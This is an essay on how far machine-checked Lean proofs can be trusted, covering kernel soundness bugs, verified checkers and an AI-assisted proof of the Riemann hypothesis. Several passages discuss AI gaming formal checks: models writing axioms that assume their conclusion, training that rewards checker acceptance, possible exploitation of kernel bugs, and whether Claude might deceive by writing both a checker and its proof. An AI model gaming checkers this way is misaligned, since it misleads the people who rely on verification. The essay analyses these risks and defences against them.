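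Someone still has to audit the statement, and it should be someone who knows both Lean and the subject. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that amateurs had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct, and that AI could often write the code for people who didn't know Lean well. These amateurs may be unable to tell what their own code proves. Other Lean users can help, but only once the code is public. Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked Lean users about a claimed Lean proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, and Eric Wieser replied that the promised file had not appeared.

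Besides reading a formal statement, an auditor can test it with particular numbers. Putting 0 into Buzzard's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem or 20 into Karazoupis's statement of Goldbach's conjecture exposes the mistake at once. For a long definition, she can ask for formal proofs of facts that should follow from it, such as the known number of elements in each sporadic group. Two people can also write the statement separately and have an AI prove that the versions are equivalent. If the proof passes, any remaining mistake must affect both versions.

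Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, with the command `#print axioms`. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teach students to use this command to tell a complete proof from a conditional one. If someone declares an unproved conjecture as an axiom and derives a theorem from it, the conjecture appears in the list. But the list doesn't include hypotheses that are part of the statement. Neither the theorem about primes that equal 4 nor the false Goldbach needs any suspicious axioms.

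### Programs and the physical world

Formal proofs can also be about software. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) mentions security policies as one use outside mathematics. Here too, the formal statement, which programmers call a specification, can leave out something important. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

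A proof about a program also relies on a description of how the programming language and the machine behave. If the description is wrong, the program may fail even though the proof is correct. Early Pentium processors, for example, had a flaw that gave wrong results for some divisions, so a valid proof that assumed correct division would not have applied to them.

Outside mathematics there is often no library of agreed definitions. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, studied 303 logic problems written in ordinary language, for which the language model had to write both the axioms and the proof. They point out that the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation is especially serious here. A model can write axioms that effectively assume the conclusion.

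Even well-chosen axioms may be false of the physical world. OpenAI's theorem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, and in it the speed of the fluid becomes infinite. Howlett notes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that this can't happen in nature. The equations must stop describing a real fluid accurately at some point before then, and only physics can establish where.

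Engineers face the same division when they prove that something is safe. Suppose they prove that a drone will stay within a metre of its planned path as long as the wind stays below 15 metres per second and the motors respond according to certain equations. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the engineers have to measure the wind and the motors to find out whether the assumptions hold. Their knowledge that the actual drone will stay within a metre of its path is therefore empirical, however well they understand the checker.

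## Errors in the checker, and checkers proved correct

In July 2026 Lean's official kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive computer searches had never found an exception. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a soundness bug, a programming error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

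### The false disproof

Ramana Kumar produced the proof with the help of AI and published it on 25 July. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement in Lean that can never be true. Anything follows from `False`, so the bug made it possible to "prove" any theorem. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

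The error was a missing check. Lean lets users define data types that refer to themselves inside a list, such as a family tree in which each person has a list of children, who have lists of children in turn. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form, and in some cases this removed part of the original before the kernel had checked it. The toy checker would have the same sort of fault without its test on line numbers. It would judge ordinary proofs correctly, but someone who knew about the gap could prove anything.

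Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the part that the kernel skipped. The false proof used a program running inside Lean to send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects suggestions to restrict such programs, because a dishonest author could also avoid the elaborator by writing the compiled proof file directly. If nobody should have to trust the elaborator, the kernel can't depend on it to keep out bad definitions.

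Kumar's proof also passed a version of the independent checker nanoda that was a week out of date. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it fail to compare a name in another kind of expression. In the part that the official kernel skipped, the proof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

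### The search for more bugs

Lean had soundness bugs before these. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that developers introduced some when they extended the kernel for version 4, partly to make it faster. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean (2026) announced a fix for another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes. By 1 August his search had led to six fixes. The release notes that Lean (2026) published on 10 August classify three of the six mistakes as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The other two had no known effect on soundness. One of the three soundness bugs could also let a false proof through comparator, the strict tool for unreviewed proofs, unless the user ran an external checker as well.

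Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. The September release notes describe all three (Lean, 2026). The first used an error in how the kernel reused stored results. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it combined earlier results in a way that could make a new result depend on the order of the comparisons. In the second, the kernel sometimes failed to classify an expression and continued when it should have rejected it. The third used an error outside the kernel's logic, in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

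The August patch also made Lean require a newer version of the library that the kernel uses to calculate with large numbers, because older versions contain errors that can produce wrong results in rare cases (Lean, 2026).

All three routes required a file that someone had deliberately built. They matter to someone who receives a proof from a source she has no reason to trust, but hardly at all to a mathematician checking a proof she wrote in the usual way.

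### Are independent checkers worth the trouble?

Paulson, who works on Isabelle, wrote in a 30 July response to the Collatz proof that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

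Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes from Selsam's search. This is limited evidence against Paulson, because the AI had found those mistakes by looking for them, and nanoda had not exposed a false theorem that anyone believed. The report does show that a user who ran both checkers would have been safe from those bugs. In August, nanoda rejected the two false proofs that exploited the kernel's memory of earlier results, but accepted the one that relied on the failure to classify an expression. The developers believe that another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, did not have that bug.

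Paulson's argument about the computing resources needed for checking is stronger. Lean's creator, de Moura, concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the largest projects. One collection of Lean code already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

Paulson also argues that kernels should assume less. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for new types of data, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules. In HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and programs outside it construct everything else. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil.

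Ordered pairs show why proving a property is safer than postulating it. An ordered pair (*a*, *b*) must equal (*c*, *d*) only when *a* = *c* and *b* = *d*. Suppose someone defines the pair as the set {*a*, *b*} and postulates that it has this property. Since {0, 1} and {1, 0} are the same set, it follows that 0 = 1, which makes the system inconsistent. If she tries to prove the property instead, she fails and has to look for a better definition, which takes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. The set {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}} works, and she can prove the property for it from the ordinary rules about sets.

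This is a good argument for small kernels but not against storing proofs, since a system can have a small kernel and still store proofs. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, showed this for Lean in August, when he released a tool that constructs Lean's data types, including the nested ones, from five basic types and proves that they obey the rules built into the official kernel. The tool catches both of the false proofs that relied on the kernel's memory of earlier results. Lean's developers seem to have taken Paulson's advice about small kernels, though not about storing proofs. They are simplifying the logic so that checkers will be easier to write, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

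### A million attempts

How dangerous a rare error is depends on how many attempts a generator makes. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a statement *S* is false, and a generator keeps submitting different files as proofs of *S*. Each file has a one in a million chance of wrongly passing the check. The chance that the checker rejects all of the first million files is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

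so there is about a 63% chance that it accepts at least one.

Now suppose a second checker, with the same error rate, examines every file that the first accepts. If the two checkers' errors are independent, a file has only a one in a trillion chance of passing both. But perhaps they are related, so that a tenth of the files that fool one checker also fool the other. Then each file's chance of passing both is one in ten million. The chance of at least one false acceptance is:

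| Files submitted | One checker | Two checkers, independent errors | Two checkers, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |

If the checkers share all their errors, the second one catches nothing that the first one misses. Lean4lean would not have caught the Collatz bug, for example, because Carneiro had copied its handling of data types, including the bug, from the official kernel.

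Nanoda's bug, by contrast, was unrelated to the one in the official kernel. A file that triggered one by accident would almost never have triggered the other, so multiplying the error rates would have given a tiny chance of both checkers failing. But the Collatz proof exploited both bugs in a single file. Once someone knows a bug in each checker, a file built to exploit both can have a nearly 100% chance of passing, even though the programmers made their mistakes independently. Multiplying the error rates is valid only for files that nobody has designed to fool the checkers and no search has selected for fooling them.

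Selection matters because the user usually sees only the file that passed. Suppose she thinks *S* is equally likely to be true or false, and that if it is true, the generator has a 50% chance of finding a real proof in a million attempts. With the single faulty checker, some file will pass 63% of the time if *S* is false. If *S* is true, some file will pass 82% of the time, because an invalid proof might get through even when the generator finds no real one. Seeing a file pass should therefore raise her confidence in *S* only from 50% to about 56%. If two checkers with independent errors both accepted the file, the chance that *S* is false would be only about two in a million.

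Training that rewards whatever the checker accepts can also increase the error rate itself, even without any intention to cheat. Tao made this point when he warned about backdoors.

So far this seems not to have happened to Lean's kernel, though it remains a risk. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made it look as if an agent had done so unasked. Breitner follows such cases closely, so his remark is some evidence, but it covers only the agents he has heard about. The invalid proofs that Kripner and Straka found are consistent with his remark, because something other than the kernel let them through.

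### Proving that a checker is correct

A checker can go wrong because its rules are bad or because its code doesn't follow them. Hales begins his assessment of Lean with the rules, and cites a translation between type theory and set theory. The translation is good evidence for the rules, but it doesn't show whether a programmer left a check out of the code. It also covers only a particular version of the rules. *Lean4Lean* points out that an earlier proof of the soundness of Lean's logic does not apply directly to Lean 4, partly because of nested data types. De Moura is confident that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the code, not a flaw in the theory, and Breitner always found the theory plausible. A proof could settle both whether the rules are sound and whether the code follows them.

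Breitner first tried to build what he calls a verifying checker, which would justify each step in a simpler logical system based on sets. Each Lean type stands for a set, and each term of that type stands for a member of the set. When the checker worked out that a term had a certain type, it would also prove that the term's set was a member of the type's set. When it simplified one term to another, it would prove that both stood for the same set. Breitner explained the idea to the language model Claude on 30 July and worked on it for several weeks. The program checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the additional proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

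A verified checker avoids this burden because someone proves once that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Con-leche, which Breitner created soon afterwards, is the first such checker for Lean written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

Every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has been proved to have a model in set theory. In the model, a true statement stands for a set with one member and a false statement for the empty set. A proof of a statement is a member of the statement's set. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`, however someone constructs the file. This rules out programming mistakes like the missing check behind the Collatz proof, including undiscovered ones.

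Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable. If people could prove in Lean, without assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a falsehood and accepts everything provable in Lean's logic, they could also prove there that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that is possible only if the logic is inconsistent.

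Someone also has to read the theorem to see what it establishes. A guarantee that a checker never accepts a falsehood would also hold for a program that rejected every file. Con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, so it is clearly not such a program. It does this in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and it needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The theorem is about con-leche's Lean code, but a computer runs the instructions that a compiler produces from that code. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a case where the two behaved differently. Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a text was defined to return an empty piece in one extreme case, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean also has an optional command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Ilunga combined that command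 with ordinary reasoning to prove that an empty text was not empty, and then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The error was not in the kernel, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days, but a similar mismatch in a function that con-leche uses could make the running program accept something that the proved program would reject.

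Con-ron is meant to guard against this. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and does not use Lean's runtime. The two compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof that got past con-leche because of a compiler bug would probably fail in con-ron. Comparing the two checkers' results would not reveal a mistake in the algorithm they share, but the consistency proof covers that algorithm.

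Carneiro is instead formalising Lean's type theory itself and proving that his checker, lean4lean, implements it. On 1 August the consistency part of this work did not yet cover the data types behind the Collatz bug, and de Moura thinks that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. Lean4lean follows the official kernel's design very closely, so we would learn more about that design from verifying lean4lean than from con-leche's proof. In October de Moura expected the work to take a few more months. By December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it.

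| Checker | What its proof shows | What users still assume |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche (in Lean) | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent; the official kernel checked the proof correctly; Lean's compiler and runtime work; so does the hardware |
| con-ron (in Rust) | It follows con-leche's algorithm | The set theory and con-leche's proof are sound; Aeneas represents Rust correctly; the Rust compiler and the hardware work |
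| lean4lean (in Lean) | Unfinished: that it implements Lean's type theory, and that the theory is consistent | Much the same as for con-leche |

Since October, Lean has included these three and nanoda, and a single command runs them all together with the official kernel. The command runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, which would otherwise go unnoticed and might lead to a wrong answer.

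### Who checks the proof about the checker?

A language model wrote con-leche's formal consistency proof, and the official kernel checked it. Bugs in that kernel had made people want a verified checker. If the kernel is unreliable, it may have wrongly accepted this proof too. We could use another checker, but then we would need a reason to trust that one.

This regress is not vicious, because people can have reason to trust a checker without first having a verified one. They can read a small checker's code, compare several checkers, or study the argument for themselves, and Breitner has written up the idea of con-leche's proof for this purpose. None of these methods is infallible, but the proof about con-leche can be useful without being certain.

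The proof reduces how often the official kernel has to be right. A user who relies on the kernel alone needs it to be right about every file she receives, including any designed to fool it. With con-leche, the kernel needs to have been right about only one proof, which stays the same however many theorems people later check. Anyone can recheck that proof with other checkers. If con-leche's algorithm accepts a falsehood, either the set theory is inconsistent or every checker that passed the consistency proof was wrong about it. The known bugs in Lean's kernel needed specially built files to trigger them, so such a mistake is unlikely to happen by accident.

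Deliberate deception is harder to dismiss, because Claude wrote both the program and the proof. Nobody has suggested that it tried to deceive anyone. Still, anyone worried about this should not rely on the official kernel alone, but should also see whether checkers built on different code agree.

Having con-leche check its own consistency proof would add little assurance, because a faulty con-leche might accept the proof anyway. A rejection would be more informative, since it would show either that con-leche and the official kernel gave different results on a valid proof or that the proof was wrong.

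The regress matters more for the kind of warrant people have. Tymoczko would say it has to end in an empirical premise about some machine. On Burge's view of reasoning, it can end in entitlement. A consistency proof is then a way to answer doubts about the checker, such as those people had after the summer of 2026, rather than a foundation for trusting it.

### Do the bugs remove the warrant?

Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to papers that come with Lean code, and thinks the truth is subtler than either. One is that the papers are definitely correct "because that's how Lean works". The other is that the check shows very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems will exploit whatever earns them a reward.

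Whether news of a bug undermines an earlier check depends on where the proof came from. Suppose a mathematician wrote a proof in the usual way, and the official kernel accepted it in June. In July she learns about the Collatz bug, which ordinary source code can't trigger. She has hardly any new reason to doubt her theorem. But if the proof had come from an unknown AI system that had made a million attempts, she should stop relying on the June check until she has repeated it with corrected checkers.

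She probably knew her theorem in June too, although this is less obvious, because the kernel was faulty and she had no idea. The kernel still carried out every check that her proof required. Similarly, a student who wrongly believes that one may divide by zero can still know the result of a calculation that involves no division. But if she had received the file from a source that could easily have sent a false proof that the kernel would also have accepted, she would have been right partly by luck. So one user can gain knowledge from the same kernel while another does not, although both see the same message.

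The bugs also weaken the claim that Lean's kernel was mathematically transparent to anyone. The people who wrote and maintained the kernel understood it better than anyone, and they believed that it checked every part of a definition, but in some cases it didn't. So a person can be wrong about whether a program is transparent to her, just as she can be wrong about whether she has followed a proof. She may still have warrant if the program did what she thought on this occasion, but after several such discoveries, reading the code carefully is no longer enough to dispel her doubts.

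Tests could restore her confidence. The patched kernel now rejects all the invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, and she might add that months of searching have found no new errors. These reasons are empirical, so on Malmgren's stricter view her knowledge of the theorem would no longer be a priori. Duede and Davey would answer that the tests only put her back in a position to rely on the checker, as they say about testing a new program.

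Their answer fits some doubts better than others. If she wonders whether the computer overheated yesterday, a second run can remove that doubt without giving her any mathematical information. But whether the checker's code ever accepts a falsehood is itself a mathematical question. A record of successful tests is inductive evidence for the answer, much as a long list of even numbers that are sums of two primes is evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. If that record is her only reason for thinking that the code follows sound rules, her warrant is empirical, because she is using the record in place of a proof and not just to remove a doubt.

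A verified checker gives her a better alternative. If she understands why everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, she can answer the doubt about its algorithm by reasoning. Her doubts about the compiler and the hardware remain empirical, but they resemble the worry about overheating, where Duede and Davey's answer is most plausible. However, most mathematicians who use con-leche will only have read that it was proved correct, without studying the proof.

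## Accepting a proof that no human can survey

When Duede and Davey wrote in 2024, a language model that had stored an unread formal proof of an important theorem was a thought experiment. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released such a proof. He and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and he released the proof only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

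When Alpöge's proof came out, nobody could explain it from beginning to end. The code had almost no comments. His four-page announcement described the mathematics only in fragments, and in it he admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Appel and Haken couldn't go through their computer's calculation either, but they knew what method it followed and why the method worked.

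The hypothesis itself is short. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. (A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, and *a* is its real part.) The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else it is zero, the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib's version is the same, except that it also has to exclude *s* = 1, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

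The zeros matter to mathematicians because they control how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, ….

### Who checked what

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities went through these questions for the Riemann hypothesis and found no problems.

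The statement was the easiest part, because it was already in Mathlib and experts had read it carefully. Volunteers also tested it indirectly. In the 1980s Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than 1.7811 × *n* × ln ln *n*, where 1.7811 is a rounded constant. (The inequality just fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237.) Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality in Lean. If a mistake in Mathlib had made the formal hypothesis trivial, the existing formalisation would already have proved Robin's inequality, and so the real hypothesis. A sceptic can also read Robin's inequality without knowing about complex numbers.

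Compiling the code involves running programs that an AI wrote, and in theory these could tamper with Lean. The volunteers therefore exported the finished proof to a data file that contains nothing to run, and gave that file to the checkers. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement.

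For the last question they ran several checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | Exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
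| con-leche, newest version | Exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files, one by one | Accepted all, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Exported proof | Stopped without a verdict |

The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they did not support one type definition in the proof. This was inconvenient but harmless, since con-leche's guarantee covers only what it accepts. Con-ron accepted the proof soon afterwards.

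The communities' statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file. Maier, describing the situation a day later, reports that this run was still unfinished. The communities may have meant the official kernel's check of the compiled files, which was complete. Four other checkers had accepted the proof by then, so the discrepancy hardly affects the case for the theorem, but someone who read only the statement could not have noticed it.

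Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who describes a second set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had also written con-leche, one of the checkers. Anyone who suspected Claude of cheating would therefore have to worry about the proof, con-leche and the way the checks were run. They can address these worries by running the checks themselves with nanoda or lean4lean, which are both older than con-leche, using the exported proof and instructions that Sutherland published.

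Running several kernels also mattered because some of Alpöge's code skips the elaborator's usual checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had bypassed the elaborator too.

### Checking at this size

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had already shown how hard it is to check millions of lines. Buzzard recalls in his Xena post that Anthropic asked him to look at the code, and that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. He had therefore checked Anthropic's proof on a computer that Anthropic controlled. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with it, but few mathematicians could have repeated the check on their own equipment.

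The Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a large cloud machine, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Once one person has compiled it, others can skip this step, because the exported file contains the whole proof, which is all a checker needs. But the file is about 62 gigabytes, and Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, several times what an ordinary laptop has.

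If memory use grew in proportion to length, the collection of more than 50 million lines that de Moura mentions would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, and a library of a billion lines would need about 3 terabytes. Many machines could check the compiled files separately, but then a single person would rarely have run the whole check.

Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Volunteers first tried to shrink the Riemann proof by deleting everything that the final theorem doesn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. If Mathlib is already installed, a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory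 can build it in an hour or two.

Rubinstein ran the short version through comparator's strictest mode. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted it, including the official kernel and its variant that detects corrupted memory. So by 26 November the official kernel had checked a complete exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though not the one Alpöge had released.

### Relying on other people's checks

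Hardly anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of these proofs has run a checker. Most have read the communities' statement or a news story about it. Duede and Davey's argument is about a user who understands a checker and sees it accept a proof, so it doesn't directly apply to these readers.

On Burge's 1993 view, the readers could still know the hypothesis a priori. Suppose one volunteer understood con-leche, ran it, and came to know the hypothesis a priori. Others could then learn it from her, as Rick learns from Sally that 65,537 is prime. On Burge's later view, their knowledge would be just barely empirical.

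That account doesn't fit the way the communities argued. They gave reasons to think that the checking was reliable, when they could have simply announced that the hypothesis was true. They explained that dozens of people had compiled the code, that everyone had obtained the same file, and that checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Someone who believes the hypothesis for these reasons has what Tymoczko would have called empirical warrant. In a remark to Scientific American that Maier quotes, Sutherland also spoke of probability, putting the chance "that anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

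A person can have both kinds of warrant at once, like the shopkeeper who adds up prices on paper and then uses a till. After the bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, an informed reader had an obvious reason for doubt and needed evidence about the checkers to answer it. Before then, it was more plausible that readers had a default right to believe the communities and that the evidence only made them more confident.

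Breitner is probably closer than most people to Duede and Davey's ideal user, since he supervised the writing of con-leche and has explained the idea of its consistency proof. In his December post he recalls that the volunteers "reached for" con-leche when they rushed to check Alpöge's proof. Most of them had not studied it as he had. They ran the checker themselves but relied on other people for reasons to trust it.

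A week before Alpöge's release, Friedman remarked in Proofs and Prompts that believing Lean is basically an appeal to authority. His remark describes most believers in the Riemann hypothesis fairly well. A number theorist who cites a published theorem may be relying on authority too, but if she doubts it she can usually read the proof. In the first days after the release, a doubter could only run another checker or study the checkers more closely.

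### Can the proof be passed on?

Easwaran proposed in 2009 that a proof must be transferable, meaning that its steps alone must be able to convince an expert, without the author's word about how the proof came about. This requirement would explain why mathematicians don't accept probabilistic tests as proofs even when the risk of error is tiny.

The Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers, is a good example. Take 2,047, which is not prime because it equals 23 × 89. To test it with the number 2, we raise 2 to the power 1,023 and divide by 2,047. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1, and 1,023 is 11 × 93, the result also leaves remainder 1, so 2,047 passes. It also passes with 4, 8, 16 and all higher powers of 2, for the same reason.

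An author could truthfully report that 2,047, which is composite, passed ten rounds of the test with the numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. If she had chosen the ten numbers at random, a composite number would have had less than a one in a million chance of passing every round. A reader can confirm all ten calculations and still reach a false conclusion, because the argument depends on how the author chose the numbers, and the calculations don't show that. The reader can run the test again with her own numbers, but the next reader will have to either trust her choice or repeat the test.

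Alpöge's file does not have this problem. An expert who considered every line would need nothing else, however Claude chose the lines, so the file is transferable in principle. But no expert can consider 17 million lines, and people instead passed on a report that a program had accepted them. A report like that has no steps to consider, so a kernel run is not itself a transferable proof and at best shows that one exists.

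Easwaran requires that experts become convinced by the steps of a proof, and being able to repeat the kernel's run is not enough to meet that requirement, since every expert can repeat a Miller–Rabin test too. Repetition gives each expert her own evidence, as repeating an experiment does. The kernel's evidence still differs in kind from Miller–Rabin's, because each run goes through every step of a deduction, whereas each Miller–Rabin test samples only some of the numbers that could expose a composite.

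Sernau's version comes much closer to being transferable in practice. At a minute per line, an expert could read all 76,000 lines in about 1,270 hours, or eight months of full-time work, not counting the parts of Mathlib she already knew. Mathematicians have spent longer than that on a single proof. The Riemann hypothesis therefore always had a proof short enough to survey, although for five days the only known proof was too long.

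### Shareable and intelligible proofs

De Toffoli and Duede returned to the notion of proof in December, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs for giving them reasons that do not depend on testimony. In principle, anyone can check a proof without trusting anyone else, but to do so, mathematicians must be able to grasp its ideas and share them. Anyone with enough disk space can copy Alpöge's file, but when he released it, mathematicians could not share its ideas in this way.

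This seems to conflict with what Duede and Davey argued in 2024. If a proof has to be intelligible before it can justify a belief, then checking an unintelligible proof can't give anyone a priori knowledge. De Toffoli and Duede come close to saying so when they write that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to serve as "appropriate justification for mathematical beliefs".

The two positions are compatible if the newer one is about what should be called a "proof". A person who understands con-leche and runs it on Alpöge's file can know that the hypothesis is true, and even that a formal proof of it exists, although nobody has a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense. Her justification comes from the check, not from understanding the argument. Because she doesn't rely on anyone's testimony about the theorem, her justification may also meet the standard that made intelligible proofs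 special. The positions are harder to reconcile for people who only read the communities' statement, since they rely on testimony.

A second document from 20 November complicates the argument for intelligibility. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

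McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated Masullo's draft into Lean and identified 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This shows that an argument written for people to read can still be very hard for them to judge. It doesn't refute De Toffoli and Duede, because an invalid argument is not a proof on anyone's definition. Mathematicians soon had good reason to believe the other text released that day, even though nobody could read it.

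### Knowing and understanding

Friedman gives a different reason for dissatisfaction with Lean certificates. He borrows from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Lean takes over the sceptic's role. But in Friedman's view, mathematicians also direct that scepticism at themselves. Someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points comes to see why two is the maximum. Someone who only waits for the verdict of Lean's kernel doesn't gain that kind of understanding.

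Buzzard described understanding in similar terms in a July interview with Fortune (2026). To understand something, he said, is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. He wouldn't believe someone who told him that 131 × 137 is four million, because he knows that two odd numbers can't have an even product. The Riemann hypothesis is still unexplained by that standard. McBurnett quotes his reaction to Alpöge's proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

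Buzzard's example also shows that understanding can protect people from error by letting them reject some wrong answers without repeating the calculation. Nobody could yet judge Alpöge's proof in this way. Mathematicians had other evidence for the hypothesis, since computers had found that the first ten trillion zeros off the negative axis all have real part 1/2. If a checker had accepted a *disproof*, they would have suspected the checker, as they did with the Collatz conjecture.

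A defender of machine-checked proofs can reply that knowledge and understanding are different goods, and that knowledge is worth having even without understanding. The Miller–Rabin test illustrates this too. Building on Gary Miller's work from 1976, Eric Bach proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions is true, every odd composite number *n* fails the test for some number below 2(ln *n*)². For 2,047, that means trying the numbers up to 116, though 3 is enough to show that it is composite. For a 300-digit number, it means fewer than a million rounds. If the hypothesis is true, passing every round proves that the number is prime, without any random choices.

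Alpöge's code proves the generalised hypothesis that Bach had to assume, so a person can use the test in this way without knowing why the hypothesis holds. The practical gain is small here, because mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime. But thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Maier notes, and many of them rest on an intelligible argument that lacked only that premise, which is now proved.

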